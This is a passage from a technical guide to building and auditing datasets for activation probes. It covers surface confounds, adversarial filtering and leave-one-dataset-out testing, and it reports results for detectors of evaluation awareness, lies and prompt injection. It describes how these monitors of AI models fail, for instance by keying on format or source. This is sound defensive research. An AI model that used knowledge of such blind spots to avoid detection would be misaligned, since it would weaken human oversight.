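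*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) applies this kind of check to probes that distinguish tests from ordinary use. After standard training, a probe classified as tests 94.5% of ordinary requests that had been rewritten in benchmark format. When the training data included both formats in both classes, the figure fell to 7.2%.

Training on only two cells is a worst case, because the correlate matches the label perfectly there. A probe trained on the full dataset may do much better, so the builder should also measure that probe's accuracy in each cell. In the first section's code example, the probe misclassified all English code and all Spanish prose, even though its overall accuracy was 90%.

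### How pairs distort the checks

Minimal pairs can make a dataset look cleaner than it is on several of these checks. For example, a random split that separates the members of a pair can push a surface classifier's accuracy below 50% even if the dataset contains surface cues.

Yen saw this effect in an activation probe. The training data contained two versions of each question, one with a passage that contradicted the known answer. Accuracy at layer 8 was 24.4% with a random split and 56% when both versions of each question were kept on the same side of the split. In Kumar's study of honest and false answers, a word-count classifier also scored slightly below 0.5 on the two largest models, which inflated the probe's apparent lead over it. Kumar doesn't explain the low scores, which could come from splitting the two answers to a question between training and test data, or from chance.

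Pairs also weaken the z-test. Suppose that a word appears in both members of 90 pairs, and in only the positive member of 20 others. It then appears in 200 texts, 110 of them positive, and z is only 1.41. But the 90 pairs contain no information about the word's link with the label, since they add one text to each class. The better test uses only the pairs that differ:

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

Here b is the number of pairs in which only the positive member contains the word, and c is the number in which only the negative member does. With b = 20 and c = 0, z is 4.47, which is above the cut-off.

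AUROC can similarly understate a surface cue in paired data. Suppose a surface classifier's scores vary between contexts with a standard deviation of 3, and every edit raises the positive member's score by 1. The AUROC over all texts is only 0.59, even though the positive member scores higher in every pair. A difference-of-means probe can still pick up the cue, because subtracting the means removes the shared context. For paired data, the builder should therefore also train the baselines on within-pair differences and report the share of held-out pairs they rank correctly.

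### What random labels can and can't detect

Another common check uses random labels. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked whether a probe's accuracy came from the activations or from the probe's capacity to memorise. They studied probes that identify a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random part of speech and kept it the same in every sentence, so a probe could learn the labels only by memorising them word by word. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

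| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network was hardly more accurate than the linear probe on real labels, but it could memorise far more, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about what ELMo represents.

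Random labels can't reveal a confound, because they break its link with the label too. In the code example, a probe can do very well on the real labels by detecting Spanish, and poorly on the random ones. Its selectivity will then be high, perhaps higher than in a clean dataset, because the confound makes the real task easier. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the intended property, but this holds only if nothing else in the dataset predicts the label.

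The measure has critics even for its original purpose. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that the best solution to the control task would be a lookup table with no trained parameters, so the task is unlike a real language task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether success on random labels comes from the probe alone. Hewitt and Liang found that the same linear probe was less selective on ELMo's first layer (26.0) than on its second (31.4), so the representation seems to matter too. They suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer.

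For whole texts, the usual control is to shuffle the labels. A probe trained on shuffled labels should score close to chance on held-out texts. If it doesn't, the procedure has a flaw, such as a leak between training and test data. The control must repeat every choice in the original analysis, including the choice of the best layer. When Noël scrambled the labels behind published directions for detecting tests and again took the best layer, the scores were 70 to 116% as far from 0.5 as the published ones. On a contrast with only 170 claims, Yen found that random directions had AUROCs from 0.09 to 0.91, so a single probe's AUROC of 0.9 on so few texts could be due to chance.

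### Reading the scores

Several recent probe papers publish surface baselines. The table gives AUROCs.

| Dataset | Length alone | Words or characters | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and real requests (Noël) | 0.595 | 0.993 | Not comparable |
| Harmful and harmless instructions (Noël) | 0.799 | 0.993 | Near 1.0 |
| XSTest (Tsatsos) | 0.508 | 0.728 | 0.878–0.931 |
| OR-Bench, trained on XSTest (Tsatsos) | – | 0.640 | 0.669–0.840 |
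| Toxicity and jailbreaks (*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*) | – | 0.90–0.98 | – |
| Sentiment (*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*) | – | 0.83 | 0.97 |

A high surface score means the dataset contains cues that the probe could use, but the probe may not use them. McKenzie and colleagues' training data contained word cues, yet their probes transferred to outside text better than a word-statistics classifier did. The builder can test the probe on texts that the surface classifier gets wrong, after checking that their labels are correct. If the probe also gets most of them wrong, it probably relies on similar cues.

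A simple classifier that scores at chance rules out only the confounds its features can detect. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) chose its best probes on the same set of tests and real requests that Noël audited, and compared probes with simple classifiers based on prompt length or special tokens. On that set, length alone scores 0.595, fairly close to chance, but word counts separate the classes almost perfectly. Word counts also miss some confounds. In a crossed swap of cities and countries, they score exactly 0.5, even though the true statements are also the more plausible ones.

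The gap between a probe and its baseline doesn't measure how much of the concept the probe has learned, because a confound that word counts can't capture, such as plausibility, raises the probe's score but not the baseline's. The gap also depends on the benchmark. Tsatsos's probes beat the text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 on XSTest, but by as little as 0.03 on OR-Bench.

### An audit of an invented dataset

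Suppose that a builder wants to detect false replies and has 1,000 questions, each with one true and one false reply. A generator wrote both. The audit keeps pairs together and finds:

| Check | Result | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Label review, 100 replies per class | 2 errors among false replies, 9 among true ones | Recheck every true reply |
| Duplicates | 12 questions appear on both sides of the split, reworded | Keep each group on one side |
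| Length | AUROC 0.57, but the false reply is longer in 88% of pairs | Rewrite to equal length |
| Single words | "Actually" is only in the false reply in 64 pairs, only in the true one in 6 (z = 6.9) | Use it equally in both classes |
| Question alone | AUROC 0.50 | None, as expected by design |
| Bag of words | AUROC 0.66, with 91% of pairs ranked correctly | Repeat after rewriting |
| Token embeddings | AUROC 0.68 | Repeat after rewriting |
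| Trained on long false and short true replies, tested on the reverse | AUROC 0.34 | Balance length closely |

The builder shouldn't train the final probe on this version. The AUROCs for length and words look modest, but within a pair, either feature is nearly enough to identify the false reply. The cell test also shows that length affects this model's activations more than falsehood does, so even a small length imbalance could distort the probe. Adding questions wouldn't help, because the problem is in how the generator writes false replies. The builder should correct the true replies, rewrite both classes to the same length and repeat the audit. Training can go ahead once length and word counts each rank close to half of the pairs correctly and a trial probe is accurate on short and long replies of both classes.

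## Removing examples that surface features can predict

When an audit finds surface cues, the builder can rewrite the affected examples or delete them. Adversarial filtering automates the deletion. It trains simple classifiers on part of the dataset and removes the held-out examples they label correctly, on the assumption that those examples contain a shortcut. Researchers developed it between 2018 and 2020 to make language benchmarks harder, and most of the evidence about it comes from fine-tuned models of that period.

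### From SWAG to HellaSwag

Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018), in *SWAG*, introduced the method to build 113,000 multiple-choice questions about what happens next in a video. Each question has one correct ending and three wrong ones. A small language model wrote 1,023 candidate wrong endings for each question, and the filter repeated three steps:

1. Train a classifier on a random 80% of the questions to tell real endings from generated ones.
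2. In the other questions, find the generated endings that the classifier scores below the real one.
3. Replace two of these easy endings with candidates that the classifier scores higher.

The classifier combined four models that looked mainly at style, such as an ending's length and choice of words. Filtering reduced its accuracy from about 60% to near chance. People answered 88% of the questions in the finished dataset correctly, while the best models of the time stayed below 60%.

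BERT soon reached 86.7% accuracy. *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) found that BERT was still 74.8% accurate when it saw only the four endings, and 60.4% accurate when the words in those endings were also shuffled, compared with 25% for guessing. The filter had removed the cues that its four simple models could detect but left others that BERT could use.

When the filter was rerun with BERT as the classifier, BERT's accuracy never fell below about 75% on endings from SWAG's original generator, but it fell below 30% on endings from GPT, a better language model. A filter can only choose among the examples it receives, so it can't fix a dataset in which every example of one class has the same recognisable style.

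### AFLite step by step

SWAG's method needs a large pool of spare examples and a newly trained model in every round. AFLite, short for lightweight adversarial filtering, needs neither. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WinoGrande*, introduced it for a benchmark of fill-in-the-blank questions, and Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, tested it more widely. It works as follows:

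1. Convert each example into a fixed list of numbers, its features.
2. Split the dataset at random many times. For each split, train a linear classifier on one part and predict the labels of the rest.
3. Give each example a predictability score, the share of its held-out predictions that were correct.
4. Remove the examples with the highest scores, up to a fixed number per round, as long as their scores reach a threshold.
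5. Repeat from step 2 until too few examples reach the threshold or the dataset has shrunk to a chosen size.

| Setting | WinoGrande | SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers per round | 64 | 64 |
| Training examples for each classifier | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Most examples removed per round | 500 | 10,000 |
| Score threshold | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Examples kept | 12,282 of about 44,000 | 92,000 of 550,000 |

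A simpler version in *Getting Sick After Seeing a Doctor?* (2023) trains 20 logistic regressions and removes every example that scores above 0.8.

The next table follows five texts through a small run for high-stakes detection. The features are word counts, the threshold is 0.75 and each round removes at most two texts. The scores are invented, and a real run would need hundreds of texts.

| Text | Stakes | Round 1 | Round 2 |
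|---|---|---|---|
| "This is a crisis, the ward has no oxygen." | High | 0.95 | Removed |
| "My cat has a minor scratch by her whiskers." | Low | 0.90 | Removed |
| "The dam is cracking and the town is in crisis." | High | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| "He drank the drain cleaner and can't speak." | High | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| "Which chapter of the novel has the crisis?" | Low | 0.10 | 0.35 |

Three texts reach the threshold in round 1, but the filter removes only the two with the highest scores. The word "crisis" then predicts high stakes less well, so the dam text's score drops and the novel text's score rises. No text reaches 0.75 in round 2, so the filter stops. If every text has the same number of predictions, the average score is the classifiers' held-out accuracy, which has fallen from 64% to 48%.

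Removing all three texts at once would have left "crisis" only in a low-stakes text, where it would predict the opposite label. Filtering in rounds limits such overcorrection. Le Bras and colleagues also found it more thorough. RoBERTa was 62.6% accurate on SNLI after filtering in rounds, but 72.1% after a single pass with one model, though both methods left the same number of examples.

### Published effects on fine-tuned models

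Filtering made SNLI much harder for models and somewhat harder for people. When Le Bras and colleagues filtered both the training and test data, RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 92.6% to 62.6%, and human accuracy fell from 88.1% to 77.8%. The smaller training set explains little of RoBERTa's drop, since the model was still 88.3% accurate after training on 92,000 randomly chosen examples.

A milder filter kept 182,000 examples, and models trained on them were tested on other datasets to measure generalisation. HANS, the test set of exceptions to the link between word overlap and entailment, has three parts.

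| Test | All 550,000 | Random 182,000 | Filtered 182,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS, same words | 88.4% | 56.6% | 94.1% |
| HANS, hypothesis is a run of words from the premise | 28.2% | 19.6% | 46.3% |
| HANS, hypothesis is a complete phrase from the premise | 21.7% | 13.8% | 38.5% |
| World knowledge | 51.8% | 56.4% | 53.9% |
| Harder reasoning | 77.9% | 68.4% | 79.1% |
| Typing errors | 79.8% | 78.6% | 79.5% |

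The large gains are all on HANS, which tests for the kind of shortcut that models tend to learn from SNLI. Changes elsewhere were small, and accuracy on questions about who did what to whom fell from 72.6% to 69.9%. The HANS figures also cover only pairs where the premise does not entail the hypothesis. Filtering had left many more neutral pairs than contradictions, and if it also made entailments rarer, some of the gain could come from the model answering "not entailed" more often in general.

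WinoGrande has become much less difficult for models since 2019, when the best one scored 79.1%, compared with 94.0% for people. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) reports that a later system scored 91.2%, though it describes progress in common-sense reasoning as slight. *WinoWhat* (2025) lists GPT-4 at 87.5%.

### Why a filter shouldn't see the probed activations

AFLite's features came from language models, but using the activations that the probe will read would defeat the purpose. Le Bras and colleagues define the bias that AFLite reduces as the best held-out accuracy that a type of classifier can reach with a given set of features. If the classifier is linear and the features are the activations that the probe reads, that bias is the accuracy of the probe itself.

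In an experiment with artificial data, Le Bras and colleagues arranged two classes in concentric circles, which no straight line can separate, and gave 75% of the points an extra cue that a linear classifier could use. In the version with the widest gap between the circles, filtering reduced the accuracy of logistic regression from 83.5% to 50.7%, while the accuracy of a nonlinear classifier dropped only from 97.0% to 90.7%. This was the desired result because the linear signal had been added artificially, but in a probing dataset the concept itself is part of the linear signal.

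Filtering would harm even a dataset with no confound. Suppose the concept puts each class's mean 1 unit from the midpoint, with noise of standard deviation 1, and the filter removes the examples furthest on the correct side. Once it has removed about 62% of the examples, the two classes have the same average along the concept's direction, so a difference-of-means probe can't find that direction. Unlike a fine-tuned model, the probe can't compensate by forming new representations.

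Filtering on surface features avoids this problem but misses deeper shortcuts. Sakaguchi and colleagues compared AFLite with a filter based on how strongly each word is associated with an answer. The distance between the two answers in RoBERTa's embeddings, where 0 means no difference, fell from 2.53 to 2.42 with the word filter and to 0.12 with AFLite. This comparison favours AFLite because it had filtered on the same embeddings. But AFLite also removed questions in which a positive description went with the more positive option, a pattern that word counts would miss.

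It is debatable whether that pattern is a shortcut. In one of the removed pairs, one of two climbers can manage only beginners' walls, and the task is to decide which climber is weak or which is strong. Knowing that weak climbers use easier walls looks like common sense, which the benchmark was supposed to test. This kind of filter can't tell an easy example of the concept from an example with a shortcut, because the classifiers predict both correctly.

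A probe builder should therefore filter only on features that a competent reader wouldn't accept as evidence for the label:

| Features | Use |
|---|---|
| Length, punctuation and format | Filter, unless they are part of the concept |
| Words and short character sequences | Filter, after leaving out words that belong to the concept |
| A part of the text that shouldn't reveal the label, such as the system prompt | Filter |
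| Averaged token embeddings or a small unrelated encoder | Flag texts for a person to review |
| Activations of the probed model | Don't use |

A builder who considers "crisis" part of what makes a situation high-stakes would leave the word out of the word counts, and the filter might then keep the oxygen text. Encoders are suitable only for flagging examples because they can pick up the concept as well as surface features. Both texts in a minimal pair must be on the same side of every random split, or the filter may miss a cue.

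### Lighter filters

The simplest alternative is to train one bag-of-words classifier, list its most predictive words and remove the texts they dominate. McKenzie and colleagues did this with words such as "minor" and "trivial". The method takes minutes and a person can check the list, but their probes still sometimes made errors because of the word "minor". Adding high-stakes texts that contain the word would address this more directly than deleting low-stakes texts that do.

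Filtering by z-score covers more features. In *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022) start with an empty dataset and add examples in batches. Before each batch, they compute z-scores on the examples accepted so far and flag the 20 features most strongly linked to each label. They reject a new example if it has a feature flagged for its label. The features include single words, word pairs, length, word overlap and the prediction of a classifier that is given only the hypothesis.

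The table shows BERT's accuracy on SNLI and on SNLI-hard, the test pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong.

| Training data | Examples | SNLI | SNLI-hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 549,000 | 90.5% | 80.3% |
| Original, filtered | 127,000 | 84.9% | 80.5% |
| Filtered original and filtered generated text | 549,000 | 87.6% | 82.4% |
| The same, with more generated text | 928,000 | 88.1% | 82.8% |

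Filtering alone discarded more than three-quarters of the data, lowered the score on the ordinary test by 5.5 points and brought no clear gain on the hard one, though matching the original data there with so few examples is still an achievement. The gains came when Wu and colleagues replaced the lost examples with generated ones. Their first generator reproduced SNLI's biases so closely that the filter rejected about 85% of its output, so they trained it to avoid the flagged features. Adding the retrained generator's text to the original data without z-filtering gave 82.0% on SNLI-hard, so much of the benefit came from better generation, though this took 2.6 million examples.

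A third approach, from *Dataset Cartography* (2020), selects examples by how a model learns them. It records the probability the model assigns to the correct label after each pass through the training data. Examples with a consistently high probability are easy, those with a consistently low one are hard, and those whose probability varies a lot are ambiguous. The paper found that ambiguous examples contribute to high performance, while easy ones help training work at all. *Evaluating and Crafting Datasets Effective for Deep Learning With Data Maps* (2022) later reported that small sets of ambiguous examples did worse, which matters because probing datasets are usually small. If the probabilities were recorded while training the probe, the filter would also have access to the activations and would tend to discard the clearest examples of the concept. Using a text-only classifier avoids that,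 and its hard group is a good list of labels to recheck.

### What filtering costs

None of these studies trains the same probe on filtered and unfiltered data and compares the results on out-of-distribution text. The case for filtering probing datasets therefore rests on results from fine-tuned models, where the losses were sometimes severe.

WinoGrande shows most clearly that filtering training data can hurt a model. After training on the 9,248 questions that AFLite had kept for training, both BERT and RoBERTa performed at chance on the filtered test set. RoBERTa reached 74.7% on the same test after training on 10,234 questions from the unfiltered collection, and 79.1% with all 40,938. The discarded questions evidently taught RoBERTa something that helped it answer the questions the filter kept. Filtering also reduced accuracy in image classification. On a set of unusually difficult photographs,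 a model was 20.6% accurate after training on all of ImageNet, 10.4% after training on the 40% that AFLite kept and 8.5% after training on a random 40%.

The best reply is to replace examples, as SWAG's original filter did, instead of deleting them. This is easy when a language model writes the data. The builder can use the predictability scores to choose texts for rewriting, or request new ones for the same cell with the flagged cue in the other class. Replacements are harder to find for a collection of natural text, so deleted examples are a greater loss.

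Filtering also concentrates labelling errors, because it mostly removes texts whose labels are easy to predict, and wrong labels tend to be hard to predict. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 texts have the wrong label, and that the filter removes 60% of the correctly labelled texts but only 10% of the mislabelled ones. The share of wrong labels then rises from 3% to 6.5%. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) notes that the hard examples in such datasets are often mislabelled. In HellaSwag, many of the "wrong" endings that the filter selected were reasonable, so people were only 60% accurate on the questions from video captions. Several rounds of human checking raised this to 94%.

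Filtering does remove some labeling errors. In the artificial data, Le Bras and colleagues deliberately mislabeled some points that had the extra cue, and AFLite removed most of them, presumably because the cue predicted the wrong label. But a builder can't count on errors following a cue, so people should review the remaining texts, starting with those that have the lowest scores.

The result also depends on the model that supplies the features. RoBERTa's accuracy on SNLI was 78.9% after AFLite filtered the dataset using features from an older model built on fixed word vectors, 71.4% using BERT's features and 62.6% using RoBERTa's own. Even a weak filter removes the shortcuts its features capture, but this dependence is a serious weakness in a benchmark meant to challenge future models. It matters less for a probe, since the builder knows which model it will run on and can test for specific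 confounds on that model.

Deleting examples can undo earlier balancing. AFLite changed SNLI's mix of labels and often removed only one question from a WinoGrande pair. Sakaguchi and colleagues report that about a third of the remaining questions have no partner, while *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* reports slightly over half. To avoid this, the builder can score each minimal pair as a unit, remove both members or neither, and take equal numbers from each cell. The builder then has to repeat the audit, because a cue that favoured one class before filtering may now favour the other.

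## Testing whether a rebuilt dataset gives a better probe

A rebuilt dataset can pass its audit and still produce a worse probe than the version it replaced. Filtering discards examples, editing can reduce variety, and the confound the builder removed may not have caused the probe's errors. To find out whether the new version is better, the builder has to train a probe on each version and compare the probes on text that neither version contains.

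### A fair comparison

1. Before rebuilding, choose the test sets, the main measure and the smallest gain that would justify the work.
2. Train probes on both versions with the same model, layer, tokens, type of probe and number of examples.
3. Repeat this with several random draws of examples from each version.
4. Score all the probes on the same test sets and calculate the gain on each set separately.

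Choosing the test sets first stops the builder from dropping the ones on which the rebuilt version did badly.

Comparing equal numbers of examples shows whether the rebuilt examples are better. To find out whether they are worth their price, the builder should also compare datasets that cost the same. If a rebuilt example costs $3 and an original costs $1, a $600 budget buys 200 rebuilt examples or 600 originals. Repeating the comparison at two or three sizes helps, because in some earlier experiments edited data beat unedited data only when the dataset was small, and some of Checkervarty's learning curves were still rising at the largest size.

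*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* applies one method, difference of means, to six training datasets at all 80 layers of a model, which gives 480 probes. Using the same method throughout isolates the effect of the data, as long as nobody uses the test sets to pick the best layer. With 80 probes per dataset, at least one is likely to score well by luck.

Choosing a probe by its score on validation data from the training sources can also mislead, because a probe that uses the confound scores well there. For its tests on shifted text, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) stopped choosing methods by validation score and compared two fixed ones. A dataset builder can similarly fix the probe's layer and settings in advance, or choose them on a separate source that isn't among the test sets.

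A rebuild often makes several changes at once, such as adding matched negatives and equalising length. Training a probe on an intermediate version with only the matched negatives shows how much each change contributes. If the rebuild added text, the original dataset plus the same amount of ordinary new text is another useful control.

### Reversed cells and natural text

The test sets should include cells in which the correlate's link with the label is the reverse of the one in the original data. Von Klinski and colleagues built three such tests for lie detection. One is the brackets test described earlier, in which the true answer disobeys an instruction. Another makes the false answer more probable than the true one by showing the model wrongly answered questions and a scoring rule that rewards wrong answers. To separate a persona's beliefs from the model's instructions, the third describes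 a persona who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, without telling the model to express that belief.

Reversed cells show whether the rebuild dealt with a particular confound, but they are artificial. They also favour the rebuilt version if the same generator wrote both them and the rebuilt training data. Natural text from sources that neither version used is therefore better evidence of how the probe will perform in use. The builder should first check that text for duplicates. *When Benchmarks Lie* found that 10.5% of the prompts in its collection were exact duplicates of prompts in another dataset, and all the duplicates were benign.

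### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Ordinary cross-validation divides the examples at random into, say, five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, and repeats until each part has served as the test. Every source contributes to both training and testing, so a probe can succeed by recognising the source. Leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing instead trains on all the datasets but one, tests on that one, and repeats this for each dataset.

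*When Benchmarks Lie* compares the two methods on about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets of jailbreaks, prompt injections, harmful requests and ordinary text. The study merged two of these datasets for this test. The probes are logistic regressions on a single token's activation, and the table gives their AUROC.

| Model | Cross-validation | Dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
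| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Cross-validation thus overstated AUROC by about 8 to 17 points out of 100. The loss varied between datasets. With the Llama model, accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1% on one collection of prompt injections, but only from 97.9% to 96.7% on another. Results also varied between models. The Llama probe detected 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a set of injections in tool results, while the smallest Qwen model's probe detected none. A result from one model may therefore not hold for others.

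Eleven of the 17 datasets contain only malicious or only benign prompts, so recognising one of them is enough to know the label. A linear classifier could identify which dataset a prompt came from using the activations with 89.1% accuracy, compared with about 6% for guessing. Accuracy also fell by an average of 12.5 points on five datasets with a reasonable mix of both classes, so single-class datasets don't fully explain the drop.

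The AUROCs in the table also depend partly on thresholds, because they pool scores from 17 probes. If one probe's scores are all higher than another's, the pooled AUROC falls even when each probe ranks its own dataset well. Weak ranking also lowers the pooled AUROC, since AUROC within single mixed datasets ranged from 0.655 to 0.994 for the Llama model.

AUROC can't be computed within a dataset that has only malicious prompts, so David and Fomin rank each dataset's malicious prompts against one shared pool of benign prompts. This makes more datasets usable, but the two classes then often come from different sources, so differences in style can raise or lower the AUROC.

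Testing on one left-out dataset is too lenient if a closely related dataset remains in the training data. *When Benchmarks Lie* reports 71.1% accuracy on AdvBench and HarmBench when each was left out alone, but 44.6% when both were left out. Datasets that share a method, a generator or a type of attack should be left out together if the probe will encounter new types in use.

The same procedure can compare two versions of a dataset. The builder holds out each source in turn, trains one probe on the original versions of the remaining sources and another on their rebuilt versions, and tests both on the original version of the held-out source. A filtered or edited version would be a different and probably harder test.

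### Deleting shortcuts from the probe

*When Benchmarks Lie* offers some evidence that removing confounds from the training data would not close the gap between cross-validation and LODO scores. The evidence is indirect, because the experiment deletes features from the probe and does not change the data.

The study uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites each activation as a long list of features, most of them zero, in the hope that each feature stands for one recognisable property. It then asks how much each feature's weight in the probe depends on a single dataset. If w_j is the weight of feature j with all datasets in training, and w_j^(−i) is its weight without dataset i, the feature's retention is

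r_j = min over i of w_j^(−i) / w_j

A feature with a retention of 1 keeps its full weight whichever dataset is missing. In the study, a feature counts as a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5, meaning that it loses more than half its weight when one particular dataset is missing. Of the 50 most heavily weighted features on the Llama model, 14 were shortcuts. This number depends heavily on the cut-off, with 7 shortcuts at 0.3 and 28 at 0.7.

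Deleting the 14 features changed AUROC on left-out datasets by only 0.1 points. The author attributes this to other features compensating, and doesn't claim that shortcuts cause the gap.

That result doesn't rule out shortcuts either. Suppose that ten features all partly reflect email formatting, and that all the emails in the training data are benign. Deleting three leaves seven that carry the same cue. Adding malicious emails would weaken the link between the label and all ten features, including any that nobody identified. Rebuilding the data could therefore work where deleting features failed, but this experiment doesn't test that.

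Another result suggests that removal has limits. The author removed the 16 directions in the activations that best predict which dataset a prompt came from. Overall performance on left-out datasets fell by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. Performance on individual datasets changed much more, rising by 21.4 points on one set of email attacks and falling by 34.4 on InjecAgent. The directions that identify a dataset seem to overlap with those that help detect attacks. As the first section showed, balancing alone doesn't fully solve that problem.

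### Other causes of poor transfer

Several causes of poor transfer would remain in a dataset without confounds.

**The new text may need different features.** Kantamneni and colleagues trained a probe to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences and tested it on French translations. The best SAE feature had an AUROC of 1.00 on English and 0.64 on French. It responds to the English phrase but not the French one, so its low score on French doesn't mean it is spurious in English.

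The researchers also measured how much spurious features contributed. They had a language model rank the eight features in each of three probes by relevance, using descriptions of the features. Keeping only the top feature raised AUROC on shifted text by 0.024 for the living-room task and 0.052 for judging whether a sentence answers a question. This pruning failed for the third task, recognising politicians. The gains were small compared with the drop from familiar to shifted text, so the researchers conclude that spurious correlations weren't the main reason these probes failed. The descriptions were also an imperfect guide. A feature described as detecting laboratory equipment ranked last but had the highest AUROC of the eight on French.

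**The training data may lack a kind of text.** Accuracy on harmful requests fell sharply without AdvBench and HarmBench in the training data, possibly because the remaining attacks had too little in common with those requests. Carefully balancing jailbreaks and injections wouldn't supply the missing examples.

**The probe may read the wrong token.** On the Llama model, moving the probe from the end of the user's message to the end of the whole prompt raised accuracy on HarmBench from 43% to 65% but lowered it on a set of email attacks from 71% to 29%.

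**The training method may favour the confound.** *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) shows how this happens when a probe can classify all its training examples correctly, as probes often can. Logistic regression with a weak penalty then approaches the max-margin classifier, which has the smallest weights that put every example at least a fixed distance on the correct side. A property that varies a lot needs only a small weight to do this, so training favours that property, even if it is the confound.

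Whitening removes the preference by rescaling the activations so that they vary equally in all directions. Holstege and colleagues simulated 1,000 examples in which a confound matched the label 90% of the time and affected the inputs five times as strongly as the concept did. An ordinary logistic regression relied heavily on the confound and used noise to fit the exceptions. Their formula implies that, after whitening, the confound adds only about 2% as much to a score as the concept does. They also report better robustness on standard benchmarks.

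Whitening needs no new labels and no knowledge of the confound, so it is worth trying before building a new dataset. It may also change which dataset appears to give the better probe. If the rebuilt dataset gives a better probe only without whitening, whitening the original dataset's activations is the easier solution.

### Ablations that change only the training data

Few published experiments keep the probe fixed and vary only its training data. Some of the clearest come from *When Benchmarks Lie*, which tests several ways of reweighting the same examples. The table shows the change in overall performance on left-out datasets.

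| Change to the training weights | Effect in points |
|---|---|
| Equal total weight for each dataset | −1.0 |
| A milder version of the same weighting | −0.5 |
| Equal weight for each category of attack | −0.8 |
| Equal classes within each dataset | 0.0 |
| Equal classes overall | −0.1 |

These failures are not very surprising, because reweighting can't make the label independent of the source when most sources contain only one class. Those sources have no examples of the other class to reweight. The builder would have to write benign prompts in the style of the malicious datasets, and malicious prompts in the style of the benign ones.

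Removing training data sometimes helped. Leaving out two other sets of indirect injections along with the email attacks raised accuracy on the email attacks by 9.9 points, so related examples can reduce accuracy if their confounds differ.

Von Klinski and colleagues compared eight earlier linear probes for lies and deception, and say they differ mainly in their training data. Each of the eight failed at least one of the three reversed tests, while the researchers' own probe passed all three. This is strong evidence that the composition of the training data matters. However, different teams built the eight datasets, which differ in many ways, so the comparison can't show which of those differences affected the results.

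Kantamneni and colleagues found that one feature that responds mainly to punctuation had an AUROC of 0.82 on a dataset of human and ChatGPT text, because the ChatGPT texts were more likely to end in a full stop. A simple ablation would show how much a probe depended on the endings: trim them in both classes and retrain.

### How many test sets are enough

Suppose that the rebuilt version does better on k of n test sets. The sign test gives the probability of a result at least this lopsided, in either direction, if each version were equally likely to win on every set:

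p = 2 × [C(n, k) + C(n, k + 1) + … + C(n, n)] / 2ⁿ

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k sets out of n. With six wins out of six, p = 2 × 1/64 = 0.031. With five wins out of six, p = 2 × (6 + 1)/64 = 0.22, which is weak evidence.

| Test sets | Wins | p |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0.063 |
| 6 | 6 | 0.031 |
| 6 | 5 | 0.22 |
| 9 | 8 | 0.039 |
| 12 | 10 | 0.039 |
| 17 | 13 | 0.049 |

With five test sets, the rebuilt version can't get a p-value below the usual limit of 0.05, even if it wins on all five. With six it can, but only by winning on all six, which a useful rebuild will often fail to do. If the rebuilt version truly does better on 80% of sources, it has only a 26% chance of winning on all six. With 12 test sets, it has a 56% chance of winning on the required 10 or more, and with 20 sets it has an 80% chance of winning on the required 15 or more.

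The sign test ignores the size of the changes. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks them by size, but it still has little power when there are few test sets. If five of six sets improve and the single loss is the smallest change, p is still 0.063.

Testing on more models doesn't add independent test sets. For example, David and Fomin's malicious/benign instruction improved AUROC in 22 of 27 cases, which gives p = 0.0015 if the cases are treated as independent. But they come from three models on the same nine datasets. A more cautious analysis averages over the models first. The average gain is then positive on all nine datasets (p = 0.004), so the conclusion holds in this case. Both p-values are approximate, because some datasets may have similar origins and the leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) probes share most of their training data.

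### Why more seeds can't replace test sets

Repeating the training shows how much the result depends on chance. With logistic regression, changing the random seed may do nothing, because the usual solvers reach the same answer each time. The builder has to draw different examples instead or, better, generate the dataset again.

None of this shows how the gain varies between sources. Let σ_b be the standard deviation of the true gain from one source to another, and σ_e the standard deviation caused by the draw of training examples. If the draws affect each test set independently, the average gain over T test sets and S draws has a variance of

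σ_b²/T + σ_e²/(TS)

More draws shrink only the second term. With σ_b = 0.05 and σ_e = 0.02, the standard error of the average gain is:

| Test sets | Draws | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.054 |
| 1 | 20 | 0.050 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.022 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.021 |

Twenty draws on one test set can also create false confidence. If the standard deviation between draws is 0.02, the standard error is 0.02/√20, or about 0.0045, so an average gain of 0.03 is almost seven standard errors from zero. This is good evidence of a gain on that test set. But as an estimate of the gain on a new source, the same 0.03 has a standard error of 0.05, so the rebuilt version could easily be worse there.

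### Reading mixed results

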